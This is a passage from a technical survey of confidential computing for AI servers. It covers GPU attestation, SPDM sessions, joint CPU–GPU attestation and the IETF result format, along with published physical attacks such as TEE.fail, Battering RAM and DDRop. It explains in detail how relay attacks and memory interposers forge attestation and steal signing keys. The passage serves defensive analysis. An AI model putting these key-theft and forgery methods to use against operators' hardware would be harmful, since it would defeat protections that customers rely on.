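Independent checks of the firmware would help more. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source, but nobody outside NVIDIA can do the same with the H100's closed firmware, so customers have to rely on NVIDIA's account of what it does.

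NVIDIA can revoke the certificates of GPUs it has already sold, which gives it some power over them. If it revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU would fail attestation, and a careful customer would refuse to send it confidential data. The GPU would still run programs in ordinary mode, which requires no attestation check.

### Evidence about firmware, not about use

The report identifies the GPU, its firmware and its configuration. None of the 31 results in NVIDIA's list describes the programs the GPU has run, the model it holds or the amount of work it has done. Two H100s with the same firmware would produce matching measurements even if one answered medical questions and the other trained a model that its operator had promised not to train. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the customer releases secrets such as the key to a model.

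Some proposals for governing AI would require evidence of how GPUs are used, for example to detect unreported training. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared and colleagues, February 2026) argues that current GPUs cannot supply this evidence. The H100 has no sealed log (a usage record that the machine's operator cannot alter), and an operator with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Monfared and colleagues do not think confidential mode solves the problem, because it does not guarantee an account of the resources used and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats the mode covers.

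One proposal is to infer a GPU's use from outside by giving it timed puzzles, which take longer if it is busy with something else. One puzzle consists of matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models. An H100 took 2.3 seconds on average with no other work, 3.0 seconds while running a small language model, and 4.7 seconds while running one with 72 billion parameters.

Another puzzle tests whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes with random data, then at an unpredictable moment sends a nonce and asks for a hash that requires reading the data in random order. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. On an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, easily enough to notice over a network. The 72-billion-parameter model needed 48 gigabytes, so the model and the data could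 not both fit in the GPU's 96 gigabytes.

These results show that timing can reveal a busy GPU without any trusted hardware, but the tests would be hard to use for enforcement. The memory test occupies most of the GPU, which a legitimate customer has paid for. The puzzles show that the GPU is busy but not whether it is training or serving a model. An operator could also answer them on a spare GPU of the same model, as Monfared and colleagues accept. They did not set an alarm threshold or measure the false-alarm rate, and they present the tests as a complement to attestation.

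A sealed log might be a more direct answer, and the H100 already has some of the necessary parts. It runs only signed firmware, has registers that firmware can extend but not overwrite, and can sign reports with a certified key. NVIDIA would have to add firmware that counts the work done, and storage that keeps the total through a restart and that the host cannot clear.

Privacy is an obstacle to such a log. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could infer a customer's data from detailed activity measurements. A log of only daily operation totals would reveal much less, but it would also be less useful for distinguishing permitted work from forbidden work. The log would protect best against an operator who controls only the host's software. An operator who can extract the GPU's signing key could forge the log and everything else in the report.

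## Joining the host's report to the accelerator's

A customer with a confidential virtual machine and an H100 can obtain two signed reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. Both can be genuine, recent and correct even if the GPU that signed is not the one about to process the customer's data. Each signature covers one chip, so something else has to connect the two reports.

### How a genuine GPU can answer for another

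Suppose a dishonest operator runs two servers. Server A has a genuine Intel processor running the customer's virtual machine, and an H100 with confidential mode off, so the operator can read the H100's memory. Server B has an H100 in confidential mode.

1. The virtual machine on server A receives the customer's nonce and obtains a correct signed quote from the CPU.
2. It asks its GPU for a report on the same nonce. The request passes through hardware that the operator controls, and the operator forwards it to server B.
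3. Server B's GPU signs a correct report, and the operator passes it back.
4. The customer checks both reports and releases the key to the model. The virtual machine decrypts the model and sends it to the GPU in server A.

The nonce does not prevent this, because the operator forwards it too.

The same trick works on other pairs of reports. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes an attacker who starts a confidential virtual machine locally and forwards every TPM request to a distant cloud server. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attacker combines a certificate chain published by a respectable organisation with a genuine report from a machine they can physically tamper with.

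*PRA-TLS* (2026) offers a remedy for two programs running in TEEs on the same machine. Both programs derive the same secret key from the processor. One encrypts a nonce with that key and the other decrypts it, and decryption fails if the first program is on a different machine. A GPU cannot derive a CPU's secret, so the virtual machine and the GPU have to agree on a new key.

If the virtual machine encrypts the model with a key it shares only with server B's GPU, the GPU in server A cannot read it. The operator can still forward the encrypted model to server B, where confidential mode protects it. The two chips therefore don't have to be in the same server, as long as the encrypted connection ends in the chip that signed the report. ETSI's procedure, in which the host verifies the accelerator, leaves it to the designer to link the connection to the report.

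### SPDM, message by message

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is the usual way to set up such a connection. DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, maintains the protocol. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* reached version 1.4 in May 2025 and supports quantum-resistant algorithms for signatures and key exchange. ISO/IEC has also published the protocol as an international standard, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

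One side sends requests and the device responds. On an H100 system, the requester is NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential virtual machine.

1. **GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS.** The two sides agree on a version of the protocol, optional features and cryptographic algorithms.
2. **GET_DIGESTS.** The device returns hashes of its certificate chains, so the requester need not download a chain it already has.
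3. **GET_CERTIFICATE.** The device returns a chain, which the requester follows to a root certificate it trusts.
4. **CHALLENGE.** The requester sends a nonce and the device signs it, which proves that the device holds the private key for its certificate.
5. **GET_MEASUREMENTS.** The device returns signed measurements, which can cover its read-only code, firmware, configuration and debug mode.
6. **KEY_EXCHANGE.** The requester sends its half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The device returns its own half with a signature over the conversation so far.
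7. **FINISH.** The requester proves that it has derived the same keys. Both sides then encrypt their messages.

An example with small numbers shows why the signature in step 6 matters. Each side raises 2 to a secret power and sends the remainder after division by 101. The virtual machine chooses 7 and sends 27, the remainder of 2^7 = 128. The GPU chooses 10 and sends 14, the remainder of 2^10 = 1,024. The virtual machine then computes 14^7 and the GPU computes 27^10. Both get a remainder of 6, which becomes the shared key. An eavesdropper sees 27 and 14 but neither secret. With the much larger numbers used in real exchanges, nobody knows a practical way to compute the key from the two transmitted values without a quantum computer.

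Suppose the operator chooses 5 and replaces the GPU's 14 with 32, the remainder of 2^5. The virtual machine computes 32^7 and gets 39. The operator computes 27^5 and also gets 39, so it can read everything the virtual machine sends. SPDM prevents this because the GPU's signature covers 14, and the operator has no certified key to sign 32.

Not every SPDM device can do this. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, requires devices to support certificates, challenges and measurements, but makes KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH optional. A device that supports only the required messages could prove its identity and report its firmware, but the requester would have no SPDM session in which to send it a secret.

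Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023) explains that some devices compute the measurements in step 5 only at reset, so a fresh signature may cover an old measurement. It also warns against relying on firmware to measure itself when that firmware answers the request. If the device derives its keys layer by layer, as Caliptra does, the verifier should take the firmware's measurement from the certificate, which an earlier layer signed.

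SPDM can also let the accelerator check the host. A cloud company might want its accelerator to accept work only from approved virtual machines. In Intel's design for this, the CPU-side software ties a temporary key to its quote through the guest data and sends the quote inside a certificate. The accelerator checks the quote before it finishes setting up the session.

### Carrying the session into the hardware

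On the H100, the driver encrypts data in software with the keys from its SPDM session and copies it through shared memory. Newer systems can do this work in hardware. PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-in devices, has an option called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts and authenticates each packet on the link. A companion protocol, TDISP, governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine.

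TDISP needs a trusted security manager on the host. In Intel's TDX Connect, this is the TDX module with an added provisioning agent. In AMD's SEV-TIO, it is firmware on the security processor.

1. The security manager opens an SPDM session with the device and collects its certificates and measurements.
2. Through that session, the two sides set up the keys for encrypting the PCIe link.
3. The hypervisor assigns the device, or a virtual slice of it, to a virtual machine. The security manager then tells the device to lock the configuration of that interface.
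4. The virtual machine checks the device's certificates, measurements and locked configuration against its own policy.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the security manager starts the interface. The device can then read and write the machine's private memory directly.

The lock in step 3 stops the hypervisor from showing the virtual machine a safe configuration and changing it afterwards. The device issues a random number when it locks, and the start command must include that number. If the hypervisor has unlocked and reconfigured the device in the meantime, the old number no longer works.

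A firmware update after step 5 could undo the check. The security manager can therefore forbid updates while the interface is locked, so the hypervisor has to detach the device, update it and repeat the checks. Alternatively, it can allow updates without interruption, which suits an operator who needs to patch thousands of machines. Intel notes that an updated device may then exchange data with the virtual machine before anyone has verified its new firmware. It considers this acceptable only if the device checks the signature on the update and rejects older versions.

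Direct access removes the shared buffers but may not remove all of the slowdown. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, Wang, Huang and colleagues simulated language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters on an accelerator that encrypts its own memory. The CPU and the accelerator protected memory in blocks of different sizes, and reconciling them added 48% to 73% to the time before the first token and 40% to 45% to the time for later tokens. TDISP does not solve this mismatch. The H100 avoids it by leaving its main memory unencrypted.

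### One joint attestation from start to finish

Intel has documented a joint check of a TDX virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs, in which Intel Trust Authority checks the CPU's evidence and passes the GPUs' evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. A company could, for example, keep an encrypted model on a rented server and hold the model key at an outside key broker.

1. The driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with each GPU. The virtual machine also generates a key pair for receiving secrets.
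2. Intel's client program in the virtual machine obtains a nonce from Intel Trust Authority.
3. The client requests a TDX quote. The 64 bytes of guest data contain a hash that covers the nonce and the machine's new public key.
4. The client requests a report and a certificate chain from every GPU through NVIDIA's management library, using the nonce from step 2.
5. It sends the quote and the GPU evidence to Intel Trust Authority in one request.
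6. Intel Trust Authority verifies the quote. NVIDIA's service compares the GPU reports with its reference values and returns a signed result.
7. Intel Trust Authority checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's result, and puts the result in a signed token alongside its own findings on the CPU.
8. The virtual machine sends the token to the broker, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the company's policy. If all are in order, the broker encrypts the model key with the public key in the token.
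9. Only the virtual machine has the matching private key. It recovers the model key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPUs through the sessions from step 1.

| Evidence | Collected by | Checked by | Connection to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX quote | Intel's client | Intel Trust Authority | Nonce and public key in the guest data |
| GPU reports | Intel's client, through NVIDIA's library | NVIDIA's service | Same nonce |
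| NVIDIA's result | Intel Trust Authority | Intel Trust Authority | Copied into Intel's token |
| Joint token | Virtual machine | Key broker | Model key encrypted with the public key in the token |

Intel's documentation covers the process up to the token, and the company has to supply the broker. In Intel's sample, the token is valid for five minutes, so a thief who copied it could not use it for long. The thief would also need the virtual machine's private key to open the broker's reply.

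The policy in step 8 matters because Intel can issue a token for a machine with known flaws. In the sample, the GPUs pass every check, but the CPU platform has the status "OutOfDate" and a list of six security advisories. A broker that checked only the signature and the GPU result would release the key anyway.

If NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire, and if the service is unavailable, Intel Trust Authority issues no token. This is the safe way to fail, but a server that restarts during an outage cannot get its model key. Intel Trust Authority can depend less on the service by using NVIDIA's local verifier.

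### What ties the GPUs to the virtual machine

The shared nonce shows that all the signatures respond to the same request, but not that the GPUs serve this virtual machine. Intel's design allows the GPU and its driver to run on a different server. Intel describes the two sets of evidence as independent and does not mention any hash of the GPU evidence inside the TDX quote.

The connection between the two reports depends on the software in the virtual machine. The CPU's quote identifies that software, and the approved version should send the model only to GPUs that have passed the check, over sessions that end in those GPUs. The broker's policy therefore has to cover the run-time registers that record the driver and the client program. If it checked only the virtual firmware, an intruder could install a client that submitted server B's report and a driver that sent the model to server A's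 GPU. This also fails if someone can forge the CPU's quote, because a forged quote can describe software that is not running.

Intel's 2023 paper describes a more direct link, in which the virtual machine extends a measurement register with the device's root certificate, and optionally its whole certificate chain, before using the device. The CPU's quote then covers the identity of the GPU that the virtual machine accepted, and a verifier can compare that identity with the certificate on the GPU's report. Intel advises recording details shared by all devices of one model in a separate register from details that identify a single device, so that the register for shared details keeps a predictable value. In the sample token, RTMR3, one of the four run-time registers, is still zero, so it could hold such a record.

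The joint token also gives the CPU maker a central role. Wang and colleagues point out that the CPU maker's service receives the accelerators' identifiers and security settings, and that users, cloud companies and accelerator makers all have to trust it. They recommend separating the two checks or using cryptographic methods that hide the details. But with separate checks, the customer would need another way to establish that the reports belong together, which is harder than trusting one more service from a company whose processor the customer already trusts.

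Of the 44 accelerators that researchers used in the surveyed designs, 34 had no attestation and so could not take part in a joint check. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had complete attestation mechanisms. These figures understate how common attestation is in today's data centres, because the list includes old gaming GPUs that researchers chose for prototypes.

### Up to eight GPUs in one request

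A single request to Intel Trust Authority can cover up to eight GPUs. The token gives one overall result and a separate set of results for each GPU, so the operator can see which GPU to take out of service. In one of Intel's examples, the first GPU passes, but the second has firmware measurements that do not match the reference values, so the overall result is negative.

Intel's sample policies loop over the GPUs in the token and require each one to pass, so they cannot detect a GPU that is missing from the list. If a server had eight GPUs and the client submitted reports from seven, those seven could all pass while the eighth ran altered firmware. Intel's client collects evidence from every supported GPU, so omitting one would require altered software. A careful policy would still check that the token lists the expected number of GPUs and that each has a different identifier.

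### The 2026 draft for confidential GPUs in Azure

If every verification service returned its results in its own format, a customer who used several would need a separate policy for each. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft submitted to the IETF by Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for Microsoft's Azure cloud. They submitted it as individuals, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

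The proposed token has separate sections for the TDX platform, the guest operating system and each GPU. The guest section relies on a TPM quote and includes a temporary public key for delivering secrets. This key replaces the pair the virtual machine generated in the worked example. A GPU section can record the purpose of the check, so nobody can reuse a result from routine maintenance to obtain a model key. In the sample, the purpose is confidential computing with bounce buffers, the older method of moving data to the GPU.

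The draft's main addition is a field that records whether all the parts are "provably bound to each other" as true, false or unknown. Two valid reports do not establish this by themselves. The field is optional, however, and Kostal and colleagues do not specify what a verifier must check before entering "true". Two services could apply different tests and return the same value, so a customer has to know which test the service used.

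In the base scenario, the customer releases secrets only if every component has passed and all are bound together, and the format has no way to describe partial trust. This rule is easy to apply but hides detail. In the sample token, the overall status and the TDX section are both "affirming", although the CPU platform is marked "OutOfDate", as in Intel's sample.

Kostal and colleagues also assume that the set of GPUs never changes after the virtual machine starts. The operator must block anyone from adding a GPU to a running machine, because the token describes only the machine's state when the client collected the evidence. Replacing a faulty GPU would require a new attestation.

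The draft's most restrictive assumption is that GPUs must not share the customer's secrets with one another, including over direct connections such as NVLink. Eight GPUs could still each run a copy of a small model. But a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than an H100 can hold, and GPUs that share one model normally exchange intermediate results over NVLink. The base scenario therefore excludes the large models that companies may most want to protect, even though Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic.

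### GuardAIn: leaving the host out

All of these methods trust the CPU, the software in the virtual machine and the accelerator. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and at ETH Zurich, removes the need to trust the CPU or the virtual machine's software. It uses modified firmware on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a type of AI accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU). The operator may control everything outside the accelerator, including the CPU, the operating system and the driver.

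GuardAIn also assumes that the company that owns the model and the user who supplies the data do not trust each other. Each carries out its own key exchange with the NPU, which has a root key in its fuses and sends a signed measurement of its firmware. The NPU's report is the only one, so there is no host report to join to it, and stealing the CPU's signing keys would not help an attacker.

1. The host copies the encrypted model and data into the NPU's memory and tells the NPU to start.
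2. The NPU's firmware removes the host's access to that memory.
3. Only after confirming that the access is gone does the firmware check and decrypt the model and data.
4. The NPU runs the model and encrypts the result with the user's key.
5. It erases the input, then lets the host collect the encrypted result.

If the host interrupted the NPU between steps 2 and 3, the firmware would receive no confirmation and would not decrypt anything.

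Encryption alone is not enough, because the host still writes the NPU's task list. A simple matrix multiplication has three tasks: copy the numbers in, multiply them and copy the result out. A malicious host could add a task that copies the secret weights into the result. To prevent this, the model's owner computes a check value over the programs in their proper order and gives it to the user. The host tells the user where in memory it has placed each program. The user authenticates the check value and the locations with the key shared with the NPU, which refuses to run the model if the actual list or programs differ.

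Dhar and colleagues compared the modified NPU with an unmodified one.

| Test | Added time |
|---|---|
| Loading GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) | About 0.17 seconds, or 50% to 71% |
| Running GPT-Neo on 50 tokens of input | 16% |
| Running GPT-Neo on 2,000 tokens | 0.9% |
| Running Llama models (7 to 13 billion parameters) | Generally under 0.1% |
| Training a language model with 162 million parameters | 0.16% |

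The added time is small for large models because the weights need decrypting only once, when the model loads. After that, only the user's text and the answer need encrypting. Encryption time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the model's computation grows faster.

The low overhead applies to one user on one NPU. GuardAIn does not allow users to share a model, because the model's owner could collude with one user to copy another's data into the colluding user's results. Splitting a model across several NPUs would require encrypting the traffic between them. The Ascend 910A's processor cores can encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, while the link between two of these NPUs carries 60 gigabytes per second. Dhar and colleagues conclude that this would need dedicated encryption hardware. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and the conference's reviewers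 raised its small size as a concern.

If the host isn't trusted, it can't run ordinary software on readable data. In GuardAIn, the user's browser therefore has to convert text into tokens and encrypt them. Searching a company's documents for material to add to a prompt would have to happen on the user's side or on the NPU, whereas a confidential virtual machine could do it on the server. The host can also see the structure of the model, though not its weights.

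The way the NPU proves its identity also has a gap. Dhar and colleagues assume that the cloud company provides the public key infrastructure with which customers authenticate the NPU, although their threat model treats that company as untrusted. If the company controlled the certificates, it could certify its own key and impersonate an NPU. A certificate chain that ended at the chip maker, as NVIDIA's does, would close the gap. Customers would then depend entirely on Huawei's firmware, and the conference's reviewers noted that GuardAIn's source code will not be made public.

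## TEE.fail: theft of the host processor's reporting keys

A customer who checks a virtual machine and its GPUs together usually relies on the CPU's quote to show that the approved software connects them. This check fails if anyone other than the CPU can sign the quote. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC disclosed an attack that steals the key behind Intel's quotes by watching a server's memory traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises how the attack works and what the researchers did with the stolen key.

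The TEE.fail paper describes attacks on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server chips. Intel's own notice, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

The CPU encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to main memory, which sits on removable modules. Chuang and colleagues placed a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between one module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. An attacker needs physical access to fit the board and control of the operating system to direct the data of interest to the monitored module, and a dishonest cloud operator has both.

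Earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The attack works even though the interposer cannot decrypt anything, because the encryption is deterministic. Under the same key, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. As a toy example, let the ciphertext be (data + key + 5 × address) mod 101, with the key 40 and the address 6. The last column adds 13 times a counter that goes up with every write.

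| Write to address 6 | Data | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 70 | 83 |
| Second | 9 | 79 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | 70 | 8 |

The counter makes the ciphertext differ each time the same value is written to an address. Without it, an observer who knows that the program started by writing 0 can recognise every later 0 at that address.

Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to spy on a program while it signed a message with ECDSA, which needs a new secret number *k* for each signature. To calculate with *k*, the program looks up entries in a table, and successive pieces of *k* determine which entries it fetches. The researchers recorded the encrypted table as the program filled it, then matched each encrypted entry the program fetched to one in the recording, which revealed a piece of *k* each time.

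A thief who learns one *k* can work out the private key. The published signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, for which s × k and h + r × d leave the same remainder, where *h* is the message's hash and *d* is the private key. Take a small example that uses remainders after division by 101, where h = 20, r = 7 and s = 23. Almost any *d* fits these numbers with some *k*. But if the thief learns that *k* is 10, then s × k is 230, which leaves a remainder of 28, so 7 × d must leave 28 − 20 = 8. The only *d* below 101 that satisfies this is 30.

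Signing code that always takes the same time defeated the timing attack on TPMs, but it does not help here because the interposer observes values, not timing.

### Which keys the researchers stole

The researchers took the *provisioning certification key*, the Intel-certified key that vouches for a processor's attestation key, from Intel machines. These machines had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating, so their owner could not have prevented the theft by installing updates. The researchers then created their own attestation keys, certified them with the stolen key and used them to sign any reports they chose.

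*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain network on TEEs, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It reports that the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements and that the quote still verified as UpToDate.

The result on AMD was narrower. Ciphertext Hiding on Zen 5 chips stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory but does not cover the wiring to the memory modules. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys that the OpenSSL library was using inside a confidential virtual machine. They do not report stealing the chip key with which AMD's security processor signs attestation reports. If a stolen OpenSSL key protected the customer's encrypted connection, the operator could still use it to impersonate the virtual machine while the machine's attestation report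 remained genuine. For AMD's older EPYC "Milan" processors, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root seed of the chip key itself, using software alone.

All validators on Secret Network, a blockchain for private programs, share one master key. The researchers read a node's private key from the memory of Secret's enclave and used it to obtain the master key. They did not need Intel's certification key, so better protection of Intel's own enclaves would not have stopped this attack.

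### What a forged quote gets past

The TDX module on the attacked server still measured virtual machines correctly and still stored the right values. The thief had no need to tamper with either, because a quote signed elsewhere with the stolen key can contain any measurements. A customer's usual checks all succeed:

| Check | Why a forged quote passes |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain ends at Intel | Intel did certify the stolen key |
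| Nonce is the customer's own | The thief signs the nonce on request |
| Event log matches the registers | The thief computes both from the same list |
| Measurements match the reference values | The thief copies the reference values |
| Platform is up to date | The key came from an up-to-date machine |
| GPU report is valid | A genuine GPU in another computer signed it |

The last row is the most relevant to AI servers. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a kit from Phala Network for running software inside TDX virtual machines. They submitted an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. The attestation passed while they ran two applications without any TEE protection: a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model.

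The researchers did not need to break the GPU's keys because the GPU's report was true. Only the virtual machine's software ties that GPU to the customer's data, and if the CPU quote is forged, that software could be anything. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers describe the confidential virtual machine as the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's scheme.

Revoking the GPU's certificate would not help, because the GPU worked correctly. Huawei's GuardAIn design would resist this fraud because it does not rely on a report from the CPU.

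### WireTap, Battering RAM and the attack of 2026

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers had disclosed a month earlier. WireTap also recorded encrypted traffic, but on older DDR4 memory and against Intel's SGX. According to the Ritual essay, WireTap yielded a signing key in under 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network, which then sent them the seed for its shared secrets.

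Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory instead of only observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can capture encrypted data and put it back later. Jacobs, in *Trusted enclaves from Intel and AMD shown vulnerable to physical attacks*, attributes the different results on the two makers' processors to how they use encryption keys. Intel's SGX on servers uses one key for all protected memory, which let the researchers insert data of their choice and extract provisioning keys. AMD's SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so they could not move data between machines in this way, but they could replay old attestation evidence to make a manipulated virtual machine pass as legitimate.

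| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | $500 to $1,000 | Signing key for SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory, false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Key behind TDX and SGX quotes, keys inside SEV-SNP guests |
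| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | False launch measurement in a genuine TDX report |

TDX and the newest SEV-SNP processors use DDR5, which changed the format of memory commands and made Battering RAM's redirection impractical. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented another attack, in which an interposer makes the memory module ignore chosen writes without the CPU detecting it. The CPU later reads the old data as if it were new. In the toy table, if the module ignores the third write, the ciphertext 79 remains and decrypts to 9, which looks valid.

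De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine that they ran themselves. The TDX module then issued a valid report containing the measurement of a trusted machine. Because DDRop corrupts a stored measurement that is then signed with the genuine key, revoking the reporting keys stolen with TEE.fail would not stop it. But a DDRop attacker has to keep the attacked server running, while a key stolen with TEE.fail works from anywhere.

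In TDX's default mode, the DDRop researchers also switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its memory and then restored the original settings. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier ones only read data. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

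### Whether physical access counts

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but they hold that their products were never meant to stop an attacker with physical access. Intel points out that it said in 2021 that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore did not enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP had excluded physical attacks. AMD gave the same reply to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

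The flaw that let attackers run their own code in AMD's report-signing firmware also required physical access. AMD considered it outside its threat model too, but fixed it with a firmware update as an extra layer of defence. For TEE.fail, however, Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode.

Critics object that companies buy confidential computing precisely to protect themselves from an operator they cannot trust. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the server. They also list supply-chain tampering and access compelled by a government. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) likewise says that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues point out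 that the makers assume in their documents that a data-centre operator guards the hardware, but many blockchain services let anyone with a valid attestation join from any building, and rely on TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

The makers' defenders can point out that servers in a large cloud are hard to reach. The Ritual essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would involve too many people to be easily kept secret. It quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025 and calls the aim of removing the host from the trusted parties "a bad one". Glaze thinks the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and that no cloud company would risk its business by ordering staff to steal.

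That is a reasonable answer for a customer who fears remote intruders, other tenants or a single corrupt administrator without access to the building, but a poor one for a customer who distrusts the company itself. It is also weak because a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor depends on the physical security of all of them. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and forge a quote for a machine that is supposedly at Google. According to the essay, Google publishes its virtual firmware, so anybody can start it on their own TDX server and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud.

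Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, an attack that does not require physical access. Malicious motherboard firmware leaves AMD's memory-routing settings unlocked and can then read a guest's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because cloud companies control it, so the chipmakers' argument about physical access does not apply to Fabricked.

### Encryption that does not repeat

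The most direct repair is for the CPU to mix a changing number into the encryption, as in the last column of the toy table. Recorded traffic would then contain no repetitions to match, which would stop WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM and DDRop replay old data, so the CPU also needs to detect data that has changed (*integrity*) or is out of date (*freshness*). In the toy table with a counter, if the third write is lost, memory still holds the ciphertext 4. The CPU decrypts it with counter 3 and gets 97 instead of the old value 9. An integrity check could reject this wrong value.

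Intel already sells a partial version, an optional cryptographic integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that adds protection against redirected addresses. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode prevents tampering with other customers' virtual machines but still allows attackers to forge the launch measurement of their own virtual machine, which is enough to deceive a remote customer about what is running.

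Intel's older SGX for personal computers encrypted data differently on each write, but it protected far less memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. That encryption relies on counters, and if every 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, 512 megabytes of data would need 64 megabytes of counters and a terabyte would need 125 gigabytes. The CPU cannot hold that many on the chip, so the counters have to go into the same exposed memory, where they also need protection from replay. Each data access may then require several more to check the counters.

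*TEE Anchor* notes that the version for personal computers has been discontinued, partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026. Even if a future processor included one, servers already in use would remain vulnerable.

### Known machines in known buildings

Customers can instead trust a processor only if someone vouches for its location. Intel's quotes identify the individual CPU, and a thief who has one CPU's certification key can forge quotes only for that CPU. A verifier with a list of approved CPUs would reject quotes forged with a key stolen from an unlisted server, such as one in someone's garage. It would still accept quotes forged with a key stolen from a listed server, so the protection depends on the physical security of the buildings that house the listed CPUs.

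Several schemes supply the missing statement about location:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limits described in the Ritual essay |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The operator signs the CPU's identifier | Optional, tools not yet released, no AMD equivalent |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses check each CPU | Does not scale, no searchable public register |
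| Azure's certificates | Microsoft, through a virtual TPM | Customers cannot match Microsoft's supporting software to its source code |
| Amazon's Nitro | Amazon, in the attestation itself | No memory encryption against Amazon's own staff |

Google had no equivalent signature for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the essay appeared, although it was reportedly working on linking quotes to its own records. Intel's scheme also helps after a key theft, because if the owner resets the CPU's SGX identity, the CPU's identifier changes and endorsements of the old one no longer apply.

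The paper *Proof of Cloud*, a separate project from the alliance of the same name, ties a virtual machine's report to a TPM that the cloud company certifies. Flashbots, which runs blockchain services in TDX virtual machines, presents this as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data-centre operator. The alliance plans to adopt the method but so far relies on witnesses.

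A reader of the Ritual essay asked whether this still meant trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The writer answered that current TEEs cannot withstand an attacker with physical possession of the machine, and that keeping the machine in a guarded data centre solves this for now. But users must then place some trust in the operator, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary. Location checks would be weakest when a regulator wanted evidence from a firm about servers in the firm's own building.

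According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks already screened its operators or began to do so. The essay also notes that using several operators reduces some risks and increases others. A customer who fears altered results can run the same work with several operators and compare the results, and one honest operator is enough to expose a difference. But if the data is secret, each extra operator is another place from which it can be stolen.

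### Hardware that senses tampering

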